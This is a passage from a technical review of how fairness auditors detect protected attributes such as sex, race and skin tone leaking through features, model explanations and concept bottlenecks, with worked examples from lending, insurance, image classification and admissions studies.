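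A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real task alone would not have revealed how much the neural network could memorize. The control also changed a comparison between two layers of ELMo, because the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy with a linear probe but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

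An auditor who predicts sex from employment histories could build a similar control by giving each employer a random label that all its applicants share. A probe that predicts this label for new applicants has memorized employers. Its accuracy would then be a poor guide to what a simpler scoring model could extract, although a positive result would still stand, since employers that hire mostly women do carry information about sex. If the scoring model's label predictor is linear, the result from a linear probe is more relevant.

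Control tasks assume that random labels cannot already be present in the representation, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. This assumption can fail. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions it and describes a probe that reached 74.48% on the control task. That score would make the probe the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy and adds that low selectivity leaves the result ambiguous.

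A recent variant controls for a known factor. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained probes to separate successful from failed internal states of two language models. Success was more common early in a model's chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, trained control probes on them, and subtracted the control probes' AUC from that of the original probes. The difference was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. An auditor could likewise shuffle sex labels only among applicants with the same true employment status, which would show whether the features reveal more about sex than employment does.

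### Tests conditional on legitimate factors

That last procedure is a conditional independence test. It checks whether a feature still carries information about the protected attribute among people who are alike on a factor the auditor accepts as legitimate. Excess leakage is the special case where that factor is the feature's own true value.

When the factor has only a few values, the auditor can split the sample by value and run an ordinary test in each part. In the lending example, the model's output separates women from men even among the 140 applicants with steady jobs, so it carries information about sex beyond employment.

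Testing is much harder if the factor is income, because hardly any two applicants share a value. An auditor would like a test that wrongly reports a leak at most 5% of the time, whatever the true relationship between income, sex and the feature. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that any such test also detects real leaks at most 5% of the time, for any sample size. That is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a leak at random in one audit out of 20. The theorem requires the conditioning factor to be continuous, but it holds even when the attribute is a yes-or-no group label.

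*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial example to show why it is hard to test whether two quantities are still related once a third is accounted for. In the example, two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a random number C, plus separate noise. They look strongly related, and C seems to have nothing to do with it. C explains the whole relationship, but only someone who knew to check the thirtieth digit would find out. For any real leak, there is a harmless relationship of this kind that the test cannot distinguish from it, so a test that must never flag the harmless relationship cannot flag the leak either.

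Sex is unlikely to depend on tiny differences in income, so auditors can assume that relationships with income are reasonably smooth. Shah and Peters propose a test for leaks, the generalised covariance measure, that relies on this assumption. The auditor predicts the feature and sex separately from income, then compares the errors of the two predictions. If applicants whose feature value is higher than their income predicts also tend to be men more often than their income predicts, the feature carries information about sex beyond income. The test is valid if the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of people, n, grows.

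A positive result from this test proves a leak only if the two predictions are good. Suppose both the feature and the share of women follow a curve as income rises, but the auditor fits straight lines. Both sets of errors then contain the curvature that the lines miss, so they correlate even if income fully explains the link between the feature and gender. He and colleagues found that prediction errors of this kind are the main cause of false alarms in a widely used family of conditional tests, and that tuning these tests to detect more real dependence can also produce more false alarms. Sorting applicants into income bands doesn't fully solve the problem, because income still varies within each band.

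A negative result has limits too. The generalised covariance measure averages over all incomes, so it can miss a feature that is too high for women at low incomes and too low for women at high incomes. Someone also has to decide which factors are legitimate, and a conditional test doesn't check that decision.

### Small regions that reveal a group

Correlation, mutual information and AUC each summarize a whole population in one number. If a feature reveals almost everything about the protected attribute for 1% of people and nothing for the other 99%, that number will be close to a harmless feature's, even though a scoring model can still use the feature to treat the 1% differently.

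Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for this case, the distributional proxy test. The auditor divides the feature's values into regions and calculates what share of the people in each region belong to the protected group. The feature counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

max over regions R of P(group | feature in R) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

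Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A group's odds are its share divided by everyone else's share. Learning that a person is in region R multiplies the odds that the person belongs to the group by the Bayes factor, and T is the group's share of R at which this factor equals B.

If B = 19, a group that makes up half the population has starting odds of 1 to 1 and threshold odds of 19 to 1, so T is 0.95. For a group that makes up 3%, T is about 0.37. If the auditor used 0.95 for every group, a feature would need a Bayes factor of about 614 to count as a proxy for the 3% group, but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80%.

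For a feature with categories, each category is a region. For a numeric feature, the auditor can sort people by value and divide them into equal parts, such as tenths. Smaller regions let the auditor detect smaller concentrations of the protected attribute, but more of them will have high shares by chance, and taking the maximum share tends to select those regions. Sharma therefore suggests comparing T with a lower confidence bound on the share instead of the share itself.

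Sharma created artificial features for 10,000 records in which the group made up 20%, so T was 0.826 at B = 19. In one feature, the group's share rose smoothly with the value. In another, members were concentrated in one tenth of the records near the middle of the range. A third was a yes-or-no feature that was "yes" for 1% of records, most of them group members. The results below are for features whose most revealing region had a true share at or close to the threshold. Mutual information is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

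| Feature | Highest share found | AUC | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.204 |
| Pocket in the middle | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.098 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.009 |

The highest share is similar for all three features, but the other measures vary widely. The averages in the table fall slightly below 0.826, so the test would often miss a feature exactly at the threshold. When Sharma raised the strength of the planted evidence from 19 to 40, all three averages rose above 0.826.

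The AUC comparison somewhat understates what reconstruction tests can detect, because Sharma ranked people by the raw value of each numeric feature. A classifier that had learned where the pocket was would reach an AUC of about 0.70. For the rare value, however, even the best possible classifier would reach only about 0.52, because AUC compares random pairs of people and few pairs include someone from the revealing 1%.

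On the Adult census data, Sharma tested every value of every categorical feature at B = 19. The table shows some of the results.

| Value | Group | Records | Share in group | Threshold | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship: husband | Men | 19,716 | 100% | 97.5% | 0.225 |
| Occupation: private household service | Women | 242 | 94.2% | 90.4% | 0.004 |
| Native country: Philippines | Asian-Pacific Islander | 295 | 94.6% | 37.9% | 0.019 |
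| Native country: United States | Asian-Pacific Islander | 43,832 | 1.0% | 37.9% | 0.035 |
| Native country: Dominican Republic | "Other" race | 103 | 20.4% | 13.7% | 0.001 |

Mutual information ranks being born in the United States above being born in the Philippines as a predictor of whether someone is an Asian-Pacific Islander. Almost everyone born in the Philippines belongs to the group, but there are only 295 such people in the data. The group makes up 3.1% of everyone in the data and 1.0% of people born in the United States, so a United States birthplace is a weaker clue, but it ranks higher because it applies to most people. An auditor using a single cutoff for mutual information could not flag "Philippines" without also flagging "United States".

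The last row shows a weakness of scaling the threshold to group size. "Dominican Republic" counts as a proxy for the "Other" race category, and the value multiplies the odds of being in that category by at least 19. But about 80% of the people born there are in a different category, so someone who used the value to guess "Other" would usually be wrong.

The result also depends on B, which the lender chooses. In California census data, 29% of people without a high-school diploma were in the category "some other race alone", which made up 11.7% of the sample. Education counts as a proxy at B = 3, where the threshold is 0.28, but not at B = 19, where it is about 0.72. Sharma suggests calibrating B against features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. That would make a lender's decisions consistent, but it would also build past judgments into the threshold. The paper also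 proposes a way to adjust features that fail the test. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the research and has applied for patents on methods in the paper.

The test examines one feature at a time, so it can pass a set of features that reveal the group only in combination, as Sharma acknowledges. It works well in the lending example. All the people with any given value of the model's output are of the same sex, so the highest share is 100% and the output fails the test. The true value of "steady employment" passes because at most 67% of the people with either value are of one sex.

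### When race itself is an estimate

All these tests need to know who belongs to the protected group, and US lenders often don't. Regulations generally bar them from collecting race for loans other than mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain. Lenders and regulators instead estimate it, commonly with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial makeup of people with the applicant's surname and updates it using where people of each race live:

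P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives live near each other.

Estimated labels pull group shares toward the average. In Sharma's example, the estimates give every group member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A region in which 95% of people belong to the group then has an estimated share of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, so a test with a threshold of 0.95 misses it. Sharma's solution is to lower the threshold to 0.86.

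This correction works only if the estimates are equally accurate in every region of the feature. It fails for ZIP code, since BISG uses location to produce the label. A reconstruction test has the same problem, because a model that predicts estimated race from neighborhood data may just be learning how BISG uses location.

Xin and colleagues studied how using estimated race affects regressions that compare prices between groups. Labeling errors mix people from different groups under the same label, which can shrink the measured gap. If a fifth of the people labeled Black are White and the White label is accurate, a true price gap of $100 appears as $80. The researchers also linked North Carolina voter records, which contain self-reported race, to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. There the labeling errors varied with the racial makeup and wealth of the area and were related to prices, so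 the measured gap could be too large or too small. An auditor therefore cannot assume that estimated labels always understate the true gap.

### Information in the inputs and use by the score

A positive test is easy to overinterpret. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained models to predict default from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card records. They used 12 configurations, which combined two types of model, three ways of balancing the data, and feature sets with and without personal details such as age and marital status. The models appeared fair to men and women by the usual group measures. The disparate impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's rate of favorable decisions divided by the advantaged group's, was close to the ideal of 1. The gaps between the groups in favorable decision rates and error rates were close to zero.

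The researchers then trained separate models to predict gender from the remaining features. The AUC reached 0.65, and feature sets that included age and marital status did better than purely financial ones. Among the financial features, credit limit and the latest bill were strong predictors of gender. Navya and colleagues conclude that the default models discriminate through such proxies and that standard fairness audits miss this discrimination.

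The reconstruction result does not support that conclusion, because the reconstruction models were trained on the inputs, without credit scores. They would have reached the same AUC if the lender had made its decisions at random. The result shows that the inputs contain some information about gender, though an AUC of 0.65 is far too low to identify individuals.

Navya and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. Credit limit contributed to predictions of both default and gender, but a feature can predict default for reasons unrelated to gender. Age and marital status contributed differently to men's and women's scores. But a model that never receives gender gives a man and a woman with identical records the same score, and average contributions can differ simply because the men and women in the data differ in age and marital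 status. The near-ideal group measures are also inconclusive, because effects that favor women in one part of the data can offset effects that harm them in another.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, propose a way to measure use in insurance pricing. In their account, proxy discrimination requires that the permitted features carry information about a protected attribute, such as gender, and that expected costs differ by that attribute among people with the same features. If the second condition fails, guessing someone's gender from the features doesn't help predict their costs.

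When both conditions hold, a price based only on permitted features x is an average of the expected costs for men and women with those features, weighted by how likely each gender is. Abootalebi and colleagues separate the two roles that the features play:

ν(x, x′) = μ(x, man) × P(man | x′) + μ(x, woman) × P(woman | x′)

Here μ is the expected cost. The first argument, x, determines the risk, and the second, x′, is used only to guess the gender. Setting both to the person's real features gives the ordinary price. Changing a feature only in x gives its direct effect, and changing it only in x′ gives its proxy effect.

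The researchers applied this to about 172,600 insurance policies with 11 permitted features. A model could predict gender from these features with an AUC of 0.62, not much below the best result in the Taiwan study. Women had 7.7% more expected claims than men with the same features. They then changed one feature at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%.

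The proxy effect is small because it is the product of two small quantities. If a change in a feature makes a policyholder 3 percentage points more likely to be a woman, the price rises by about 3% of the 7.7% difference, or 0.23%. A well-hidden attribute can therefore matter if the groups' costs differ enough, and an easily reconstructed one has no proxy effect if their costs are the same. In a second dataset, on car insurance, Abootalebi and colleagues artificially made age about ten times as informative about gender, and the proxy effects of age also grew about tenfold.

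These figures come from simple regression models, and the method requires records of the protected attribute. The researchers warn against generalizing from the small effects they found, noting that other work on car insurance has found strong proxy effects for ethnicity.

### Explanations as a source of leaks

The explanation attached to a score can carry a protected attribute. Many systems explain a prediction with feature attributions, such as SHAP values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tested whether someone who sees only these numbers can work out a person's race or sex. They trained neural networks on four datasets, computed attributions with four methods, and trained a second model to predict race and sex from the attributions.

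The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of people labeled as group members who really are) with recall (the share of actual members the attack finds). When race and sex were among the model's inputs, the average F1 was 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex. When the researchers left both out, it was still 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex.

The second pair of figures is less impressive than it looks, because F1 can be high when a group is large. In the credit card data, one sex makes up about 60% of the records. An attacker who assigned that sex to everyone would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. The attack on the attributions scored between 0.72 and 0.74. For models without race and sex as inputs, the earlier results that Duddu and Boutet list for attacks on predictions alone average 0.83 for race and 0.79 for sex. Those results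 are as good as or slightly better than the ones for attributions, although Duddu and Boutet conclude that attributions reveal more than predictions do.

The evidence is stronger in the Adult census data, where the attack on attributions identified sex with a precision of about 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the attack on predictions, though its recall was somewhat lower. So a lender that withholds an applicant's file but publishes detailed attributions may reveal more about the applicant's sex than the decision alone would.

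This kind of leak does not prove that the score uses sex either. In a linear model, a common type of attribution equals the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, so it is a rescaled copy of the input and reveals whatever the input reveals. The inputs alone could therefore account for the success of Duddu and Boutet's attack. They argue that it exploits information the model has memorized, because the correlations between the inputs and the sensitive attributes averaged close to zero, but such an average can hide strong individual correlations. In the same census data, Sharma found a correlation of 0.58 between being a man and having the relationship "husband", and Ceccon and colleagues could reconstruct gender from the inputs with an AUC of 0.93.

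## How much gender information passes through a bottleneck of image concepts?

Debole and colleagues measured gender leakage in models they had trained to predict gender. Most models have some other task, in which their operators would like gender to play no part. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) at MIT studied such a case in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using a CBM that recognizes what a person in a photograph is doing. They reasoned that describing the photograph through concepts such as "a stove" would leave out faces and other details the task doesn't require, which should make the model less biased than an ordinary network.

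### Photographs and automatic concepts

The photographs came from imSitu, which Wang and colleagues had also used. For each image, annotators had recorded the activity and who was performing it. The MIT researchers took gender from the annotators' words, counting words like "boy" and "father" as male and words like "girl" and "aunt" as female. They kept the 200 most common activities, which left 20,792 images, 52% of them showing men or boys. Individual activities are less balanced, so always guessing the majority gender for each activity would be right 61.5% of the time.

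The researchers generated the concepts with GPT-3, a language model, instead of labeling them by hand. For each activity, they asked it for the activity's most important features, the things commonly seen around it and a broader category for it. They discarded concepts that were too long or too similar to an activity or to each other, which left 1,976, and then dropped those that matched few images well. Most of the concepts are objects or places, such as "kettle", "soccer ball" and "beach".

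A second model, CLIP, scored the concepts. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs to turn images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the image and text match. A concept's score is the similarity between its embedding and the image's. A linear model then predicted the activity from these scores. Training penalized this model's weights so that many became zero, which is supposed to make the model easier to interpret.

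The researchers compared this CBM with an ordinary network that predicts the activity directly from CLIP's image embedding. They also tested CLIP without further training, by choosing the activity whose name best matched the image.

### Bias amplification

The study compares the models by their bias amplification, which is how far a model's leakage exceeds that of equally accurate labels with random errors. Wang and colleagues write this comparison as

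Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

The model leakage, λ_M(a), is the share of people whose gender a classifier guesses correctly from the predictions of a model with performance a. The dataset leakage, λ_D(a), is the same share when a classifier guesses from the true labels, with enough random errors added to lower their performance to a.

In an invented example, images show 100 women and 100 men either cooking or repairing something, and two models each label 80% of the images correctly.

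| Labels | Women labeled "cooking" | Men labeled "cooking" | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| True activities | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Model with random errors | 56 | 44 | 56% |
| Model with gendered errors | 64 | 36 | 64% |

The best guess of a person's gender is "woman" for cooking and "man" for repairing. Random errors affect a fifth of the people in every group, which weakens the link between gender and activity. The model with gendered errors makes as many mistakes, but it labels 12 of the 40 women who are repairing as cooking and only 8 of the 60 women who are cooking as repairing. For men, it errs in the opposite direction. Its bias amplification is 64 − 56 = 8 percentage points.

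The value can be positive even when the model reveals less about gender than the true activity labels do. This would happen if the guesses were right 58% of the time, and the model would then amplify bias by 2 points on this measure.

Wang and colleagues found an amplification of 20.47 points (76.93% minus 56.46%) for a network trained on imSitu. The values in the MIT study are less than half as large, but the figures are not comparable because Wang's classifier received the network's continuous scores for all the activities, while the MIT researchers used the predicted labels. The networks and the selection of images also differed.

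### A small reduction

The ordinary network identified the activity in 44.10% of the images and amplified bias by 8.68 points. The CBM identified it in 41.51% and amplified bias by 8.19 points. For CLIP without further training, the figures were 30.74% and 7.12 points, so much of the bias was already present before any training on imSitu.

The bottleneck therefore reduced amplification by about half a point, or 6%, and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Tong and colleagues averaged five runs but gave no margins of error. In Wang's experiments on imSitu, the margins of error for model leakage were 0.2 to 0.5 points, so a difference of half a point may be partly noise.

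The effect is small partly because much of the gender information is outside the face. When Wang and colleagues blacked out the faces in imSitu, amplification fell only from 20.47 to 19.78 points. When they blacked out the whole person, it was still 10.08 points, although the model became much worse at recognizing activities. Kitchens, tools and other people in the picture also carry gender information, and a list of objects and places describes these things.

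The concept scores can also carry information that the concepts' names do not suggest, because the scores are graded rather than yes-or-no. Park tested this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that "has fur" might describe a truck, and then retraining the models. After this, a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. Label-free CBMs, the type the MIT researchers adapted, leaked strongly in Park's tests, although the tests involved classifying everyday images, not gender.

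The number of concepts also matters. Apart from a scaling factor, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's embedding. Someone could solve for the embedding if they had as many independent scores as it has numbers, whatever the concepts were called. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using the embedding, it can very probably also do so using random concepts, provided there are enough of them relative to the embedding's length. The version of CLIP in the MIT study produces 512 numbers per image, and the researchers used well over that many concepts.

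Gender is easy to predict from CLIP's embeddings. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a one-layer classifier predicted gender from CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs with an F1 of about 0.99. Gender is harder to see in many pictures of activities, so the figure for imSitu is probably lower. But in principle, a linear classifier can learn at least as much about gender from a long enough list of CLIP concept scores as it can from the embedding.

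### An explanation with 332 parts

A concept's contribution to a prediction is its score multiplied by its weight, and these contributions are the CBM's explanation. For one photograph that the model correctly labeled "frying", the largest contributions came from sensible concepts, including "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". In total, 332 concepts contributed, and the smallest 307 contributions added up to about as much as the largest eight. When the researchers kept only the 25 largest, the model's prediction changed to "cooking", with "frying" in second place.

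Someone who read the top 25 concepts would see a plausible explanation of why the picture shows frying, but those concepts alone would have produced a different answer. The decision depended on hundreds of small contributions, many from concepts unrelated to frying. The example does not show that these contributions carried gender information, and "frying" and "cooking" are so similar that a small change could switch the answer. However, a reader who looks only at the largest contributions would also miss gender information spread across hundreds of concepts.

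### Three remedies

Tong and colleagues first tried to reduce leakage by setting more weights to zero, so that the model used fewer concepts. This reduced bias but soon made the model too inaccurate to be useful. With about 804 concepts per activity, it was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, but with 31 its accuracy was only about 12%. A top-k filter worked much better. It keeps the k highest concept scores for each image and sets the rest to zero, so different images can use different concepts. With k = 30, accuracy was 37.5%. The version they chose for their main comparison had 43.35% accuracy and 7.84 points of amplification, both better than the original CBM.

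The filter does not need gender labels, so the researchers suggest it could also reduce bias by race or age, which imSitu doesn't record. This has not been tested. They also rounded the scores to steps of half a standard deviation, which reduced bias somewhat when k was large but made little difference when k was small.

The second remedy was to remove gendered concepts. To find them, the researchers trained the CBM to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. For men, these included "a necktie", "a football" and "a surgeon", but also "clay" and "a mat". For women, they included "a blouse", "a nurse" and "a midwife", but also "a goal". Some of these concepts are hard to identify as gendered by name, and others, such as "a football", are useful for recognizing activities. The researchers also had a language model rate how gendered each concept was, and removed the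 46 with the highest ratings.

Retraining without the gendered concepts did not make the model fairer. Tong and colleagues attribute this to leakage, suggesting that the retrained model learned to get the same information from the remaining concepts. They then kept the original model and set the gendered concepts to zero only when making predictions. Amplification fell by 0.5 points with the 50 concepts from the gender predictor set to zero, and by 0.3 points with the 46 from the language model. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. The reductions in amplification are small enough to be partly noise.

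The third remedy was adversarial training. A second model, the adversary, is trained to predict gender from the first model's output, and the first model learns to recognize activities while making the adversary fail. The table shows the effect of adversarial training on three models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Amplification before | Accuracy after | Amplification after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.10% | 8.68 | 42.83% | 7.21 |
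| Original CBM | 41.51% | 8.19 | 40.06% | 6.87 |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84 | 42.69% | 6.29 |

The paper reports that its best model reduces bias amplification by 28%, from 8.68 in the ordinary network without any treatment to 6.29 in the CBM with both the filter and adversarial training. Most of that reduction came from adversarial training, which lowered amplification by about 1.5 points with or without concepts. The filtered bottleneck's contribution is clearer when both models have had adversarial training. Their accuracy is then almost the same, and the CBM's amplification is 13% lower (6.29 against 7.21).

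Even that comparison may favor the CBM, because an ordinary network might have improved more with the method Wang and colleagues used earlier. The MIT researchers left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and applied adversarial training only to the layer that predicts activities from its embeddings. Wang and colleagues let the training change their network's inner layers, and amplification on imSitu fell from 20.47 to 6.63 points, while F1 fell by 2.3 points.

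An advantage of the CBM is that people can see which concepts the adversarial training affected. For "frying", the weights that increased most were for concepts clearly related to frying, while concepts that could also suggest another activity, such as "a kitchen timer", lost influence. But the weights of some unrelated concepts also changed a lot, so the concept names explain only part of what the training did.

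Bias amplification measures gender in the predicted activities, not in the concept scores. The scores could reveal everyone's gender even if amplification were zero. A positive value doesn't prove that the model infers gender either. Wang and colleagues give the example of children, who appear more often with women. A model that associates children with cooking will label too many women as cooking even if it cannot distinguish women from men.

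The results also come from a single dataset with two gender categories, which annotators assigned by looking at the pictures. The concepts may be worse than those an expert would choose. Tong and colleagues note that some are abstract, such as "love", when a visible description like "arms embraced" could be used instead. They suggest that a model with vaguer concepts needs more of them to be accurate, and so leaks more gender information.

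### Removing and rearranging concepts in models of faces

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found a similar problem in photographs of celebrities. Their CBM, which also used CLIP, had to tell blond hair from dark hair in data where hair color is correlated with gender. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the combination of hair color and gender that the model handles worst. A language model then marked the concepts irrelevant to hair color, and the researchers removed them.

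| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 8.7% |
| Irrelevant concepts removed | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 79.9% | 22.2% |
| Removed, then retrained to counter the correlation | 68.7% | 51.3% |

Ordinary retraining helped here, unlike in the MIT study, but accuracy for the worst-off group was still far below average. In the last version, Enouen and Galhotra used the scores of the removed concepts to identify training images that went against the correlation, gave those images more weight, and altered others to weaken the correlation further. This more than doubled worst-group accuracy compared with ordinary retraining, but lowered average accuracy by 11 points.

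A test with bird photographs, in which the background was correlated with the type of bird, directly showed what the MIT researchers had only inferred. People removed background concepts from the model, but after ordinary retraining, "water" and "bamboo" had replaced "lake" and "forest" among its most important concepts. People agreed on which concepts were irrelevant only 51% of the time for birds and 45% for a task with cats and dogs.

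Removing concepts can work when the remaining ones are not good substitutes. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that retraining a linear CBM with only bird-related concepts raised accuracy in the two worst groups by about 13 points each. A bird's beak and feathers probably reveal little about a photograph's background, but clothes, objects and places can all reveal a person's gender.

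Another approach is to control how the concepts influence one another. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses celebrity photographs in an invented hiring scenario where a manager prefers attractive applicants. "Attractive" affects "qualified", which affects "should be hired", so fixing the value of "qualified" should stop attractiveness from affecting the decision. In a standard concept bottleneck model with a linear label predictor, the effect of "attractive" instead rose from 12.3 to 21.9 percentage points. Every concept in such a model feeds directly into the prediction, so fixing one does not block the others.

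The researchers' own model arranges its concepts in a causal graph, and holding "qualified" fixed reduced the effect of "attractive" on the decision to zero. The design guarantees this result, because the graph has no other path from "attractive" to the decision. But the model computes the graph's weights from each image, so information about a person's looks could still affect the decision without passing through "attractive". Changing that concept's value would not reveal such a leak. "Attractive" is also not a protected attribute in the usual sense, so the test is weak evidence of whether the method would block gender or race.

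### Sex, age and skin tone in medical images

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) found that ordinary image networks often fail on medical scans when the data are confounded by sex or race, and proposed bottlenecks that use concepts from medical textbooks. *C2BM* (Qingge, Lulseged Yimer and colleagues, 2025) used a causal concept model to detect COVID-19. The model reduced age and gender gaps in the rate of positive predictions from 51.15 to 18.50 percentage points and raised the disparate impact ratio for gender from 0.65 to 0.98, with a diagnostic F1 of 98.45%. These figures describe the model's diagnoses, not its concepts. Equal rates of diagnosis are also a questionable goal if some groups have the disease more often.

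The strongest evidence about the concepts themselves concerns skin tone. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a set of skin disease photographs that people labeled with clinical concepts. They compared light and dark skin within the same disease, so differences in which diseases each group had could not explain the results. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,176 images of light skin and 242 of dark skin.

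Annotators marked erythema, or redness, much less often on dark skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if they marked it in 60% of the light-skin images of a disease, they would mark it in about 20% of the dark-skin images. They marked dark patches and light patches more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Two concepts that do not depend on color, "papule" and "scale", showed no clear difference.

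Li and colleagues then trained a concept model on these labels without giving it skin type data. On new images, its odds ratio for redness was 0.25. When they rounded its outputs to yes or no, the ratio was 0.17, the same as in the annotations. Hard concepts would not have solved the problem, because the association with skin tone was already in the training labels.

Annotation errors can make excess leakage hard to measure. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so annotators may have missed it there. If they did, the recorded concept carries information about skin tone that the true concept lacks. An auditor who treated the recorded values as true would find no excess leakage and mistake the annotators' errors for a proxy correlation.

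The researchers could not confirm that annotators had missed redness. They took images labeled in SkinCon as having no redness and checked whether dermatologists' captions mentioned redness more often on dark skin. They found no clear difference, but only 109 images were suitable for the comparison, and the dermatologists had worked from the same photographs. Part of the difference in dark patches may be real, since inflammation leaves them more often on darker skin.

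Standard tools for finding labeling errors did not help either. Three of them were worse at identifying redness that was mentioned in the captions but not marked in SkinCon (AUC 0.48 to 0.65) than a baseline that used only how often annotators marked redness for each disease (0.72). One tool flags a label when it differs from the prediction of a model trained on the same data. It flagged "redness present" about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "redness absent" only about half as often. Changing the flagged labels would have made redness labels on dark skin even rarer.

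## Do criteria written by experts leak less than learned text representations?

A language model chose the concepts in the MIT study. When the people who make a decision can explain what they look for, a scoring system can use their criteria instead. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested this on applications to a large master's program in public policy. It compared features based on the admissions staff's criteria with text embeddings from a general-purpose model.

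### An admissions study with bias of known size

The study used 1,112 applications from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle, each with a resume, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had given each applicant a score from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the applicants' true quality, then added label bias by drawing a random number with an average of b for each applicant and adding it to men's scores or subtracting it from women's. When b is 1, men score 2 points higher on average than equally qualified women.

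The researchers trained models on the altered scores, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5, and checked the models' rankings against the original scores. This check is impossible with real biased labels, because nobody knows what the unbiased scores would have been.

The first set of features consisted mainly of text embeddings. The researchers kept 250 numbers for each of the four types of document, or about 1,000 features in total. They left out gender and other explicit demographic information, but a model could still predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. For race, which they tested only on domestic applicants, the AUC was 91.9%.

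The second set was a rubric of 396 items. Of these, 335 came from transcripts and included the applicant's major and grade in microeconomics. Another 39 described the letters of recommendation, 14 rated the essays and 8 summarized work history. The researchers started from the officers' scoring guide and observed how the officers made decisions. When an early model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgments, the researchers looked for criteria they had missed. GPT-5 mini, a language model, then read every application and filled in the items.

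Predicting gender from the rubric gave an AUC of only about 62%. Some of this predictive power comes from proxy correlation, since economics, business and engineering majors in the sample were disproportionately men. Isley and colleagues did not compare the language model's answers with values recorded by hand, so the rest could be either proxy correlation or excess leakage.

The researchers tested one possible cause of excess leakage, that a language model might rate the same letter differently when it describes a woman. They had the model score male and female versions of each essay, resume and letter. Most average differences were close to zero, although a few items shifted detectably. The researchers did not vary the transcripts, which contained no names or references to gender, so the test covered only 61 of the 396 items. It also used only one language model.

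### How a model inherits label bias

To measure bias, Isley and colleagues adapted the correspondence experiment. They used language models to produce a male and a female version of each application, changing the name, pronouns, titles, family roles and gender-specific memberships such as sororities. They left alone interests and jobs that only correlate with gender, such as ballet or nursing. The bias of a scoring model h is the average difference between its scores for the two versions:

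bias_T(h) = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))]

Here X is an application, and T(X, m) and T(X, f) are its male and female versions. A positive value means the model gives the male version a higher score.

The paper's Proposition 2 shows how much of the bias in the labels such a model inherits. It assumes that the added bias depends only on gender and that the model predicts the biased labels as well as its features allow:

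bias_T(ν) = bias_T(μ) + (E[B | man] − E[B | woman]) × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))]

The model ν is trained on the biased labels, and μ is the same kind of model trained on the true scores. B is the bias added to a label, and π is the probability that an applicant is a man, given the features. A model's bias equals its baseline bias plus the product of the label bias and how strongly the features encode gender.

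The formula follows from how a good predictor handles uncertain gender. If men's labels are b points too high and women's are b points too low, someone who is a man with probability π has an expected label bias of bπ − b(1 − π), or b(2π − 1). The best prediction of the biased label includes this amount. When changing the name and pronouns raises π, the predicted score rises by 2b times the increase in π.

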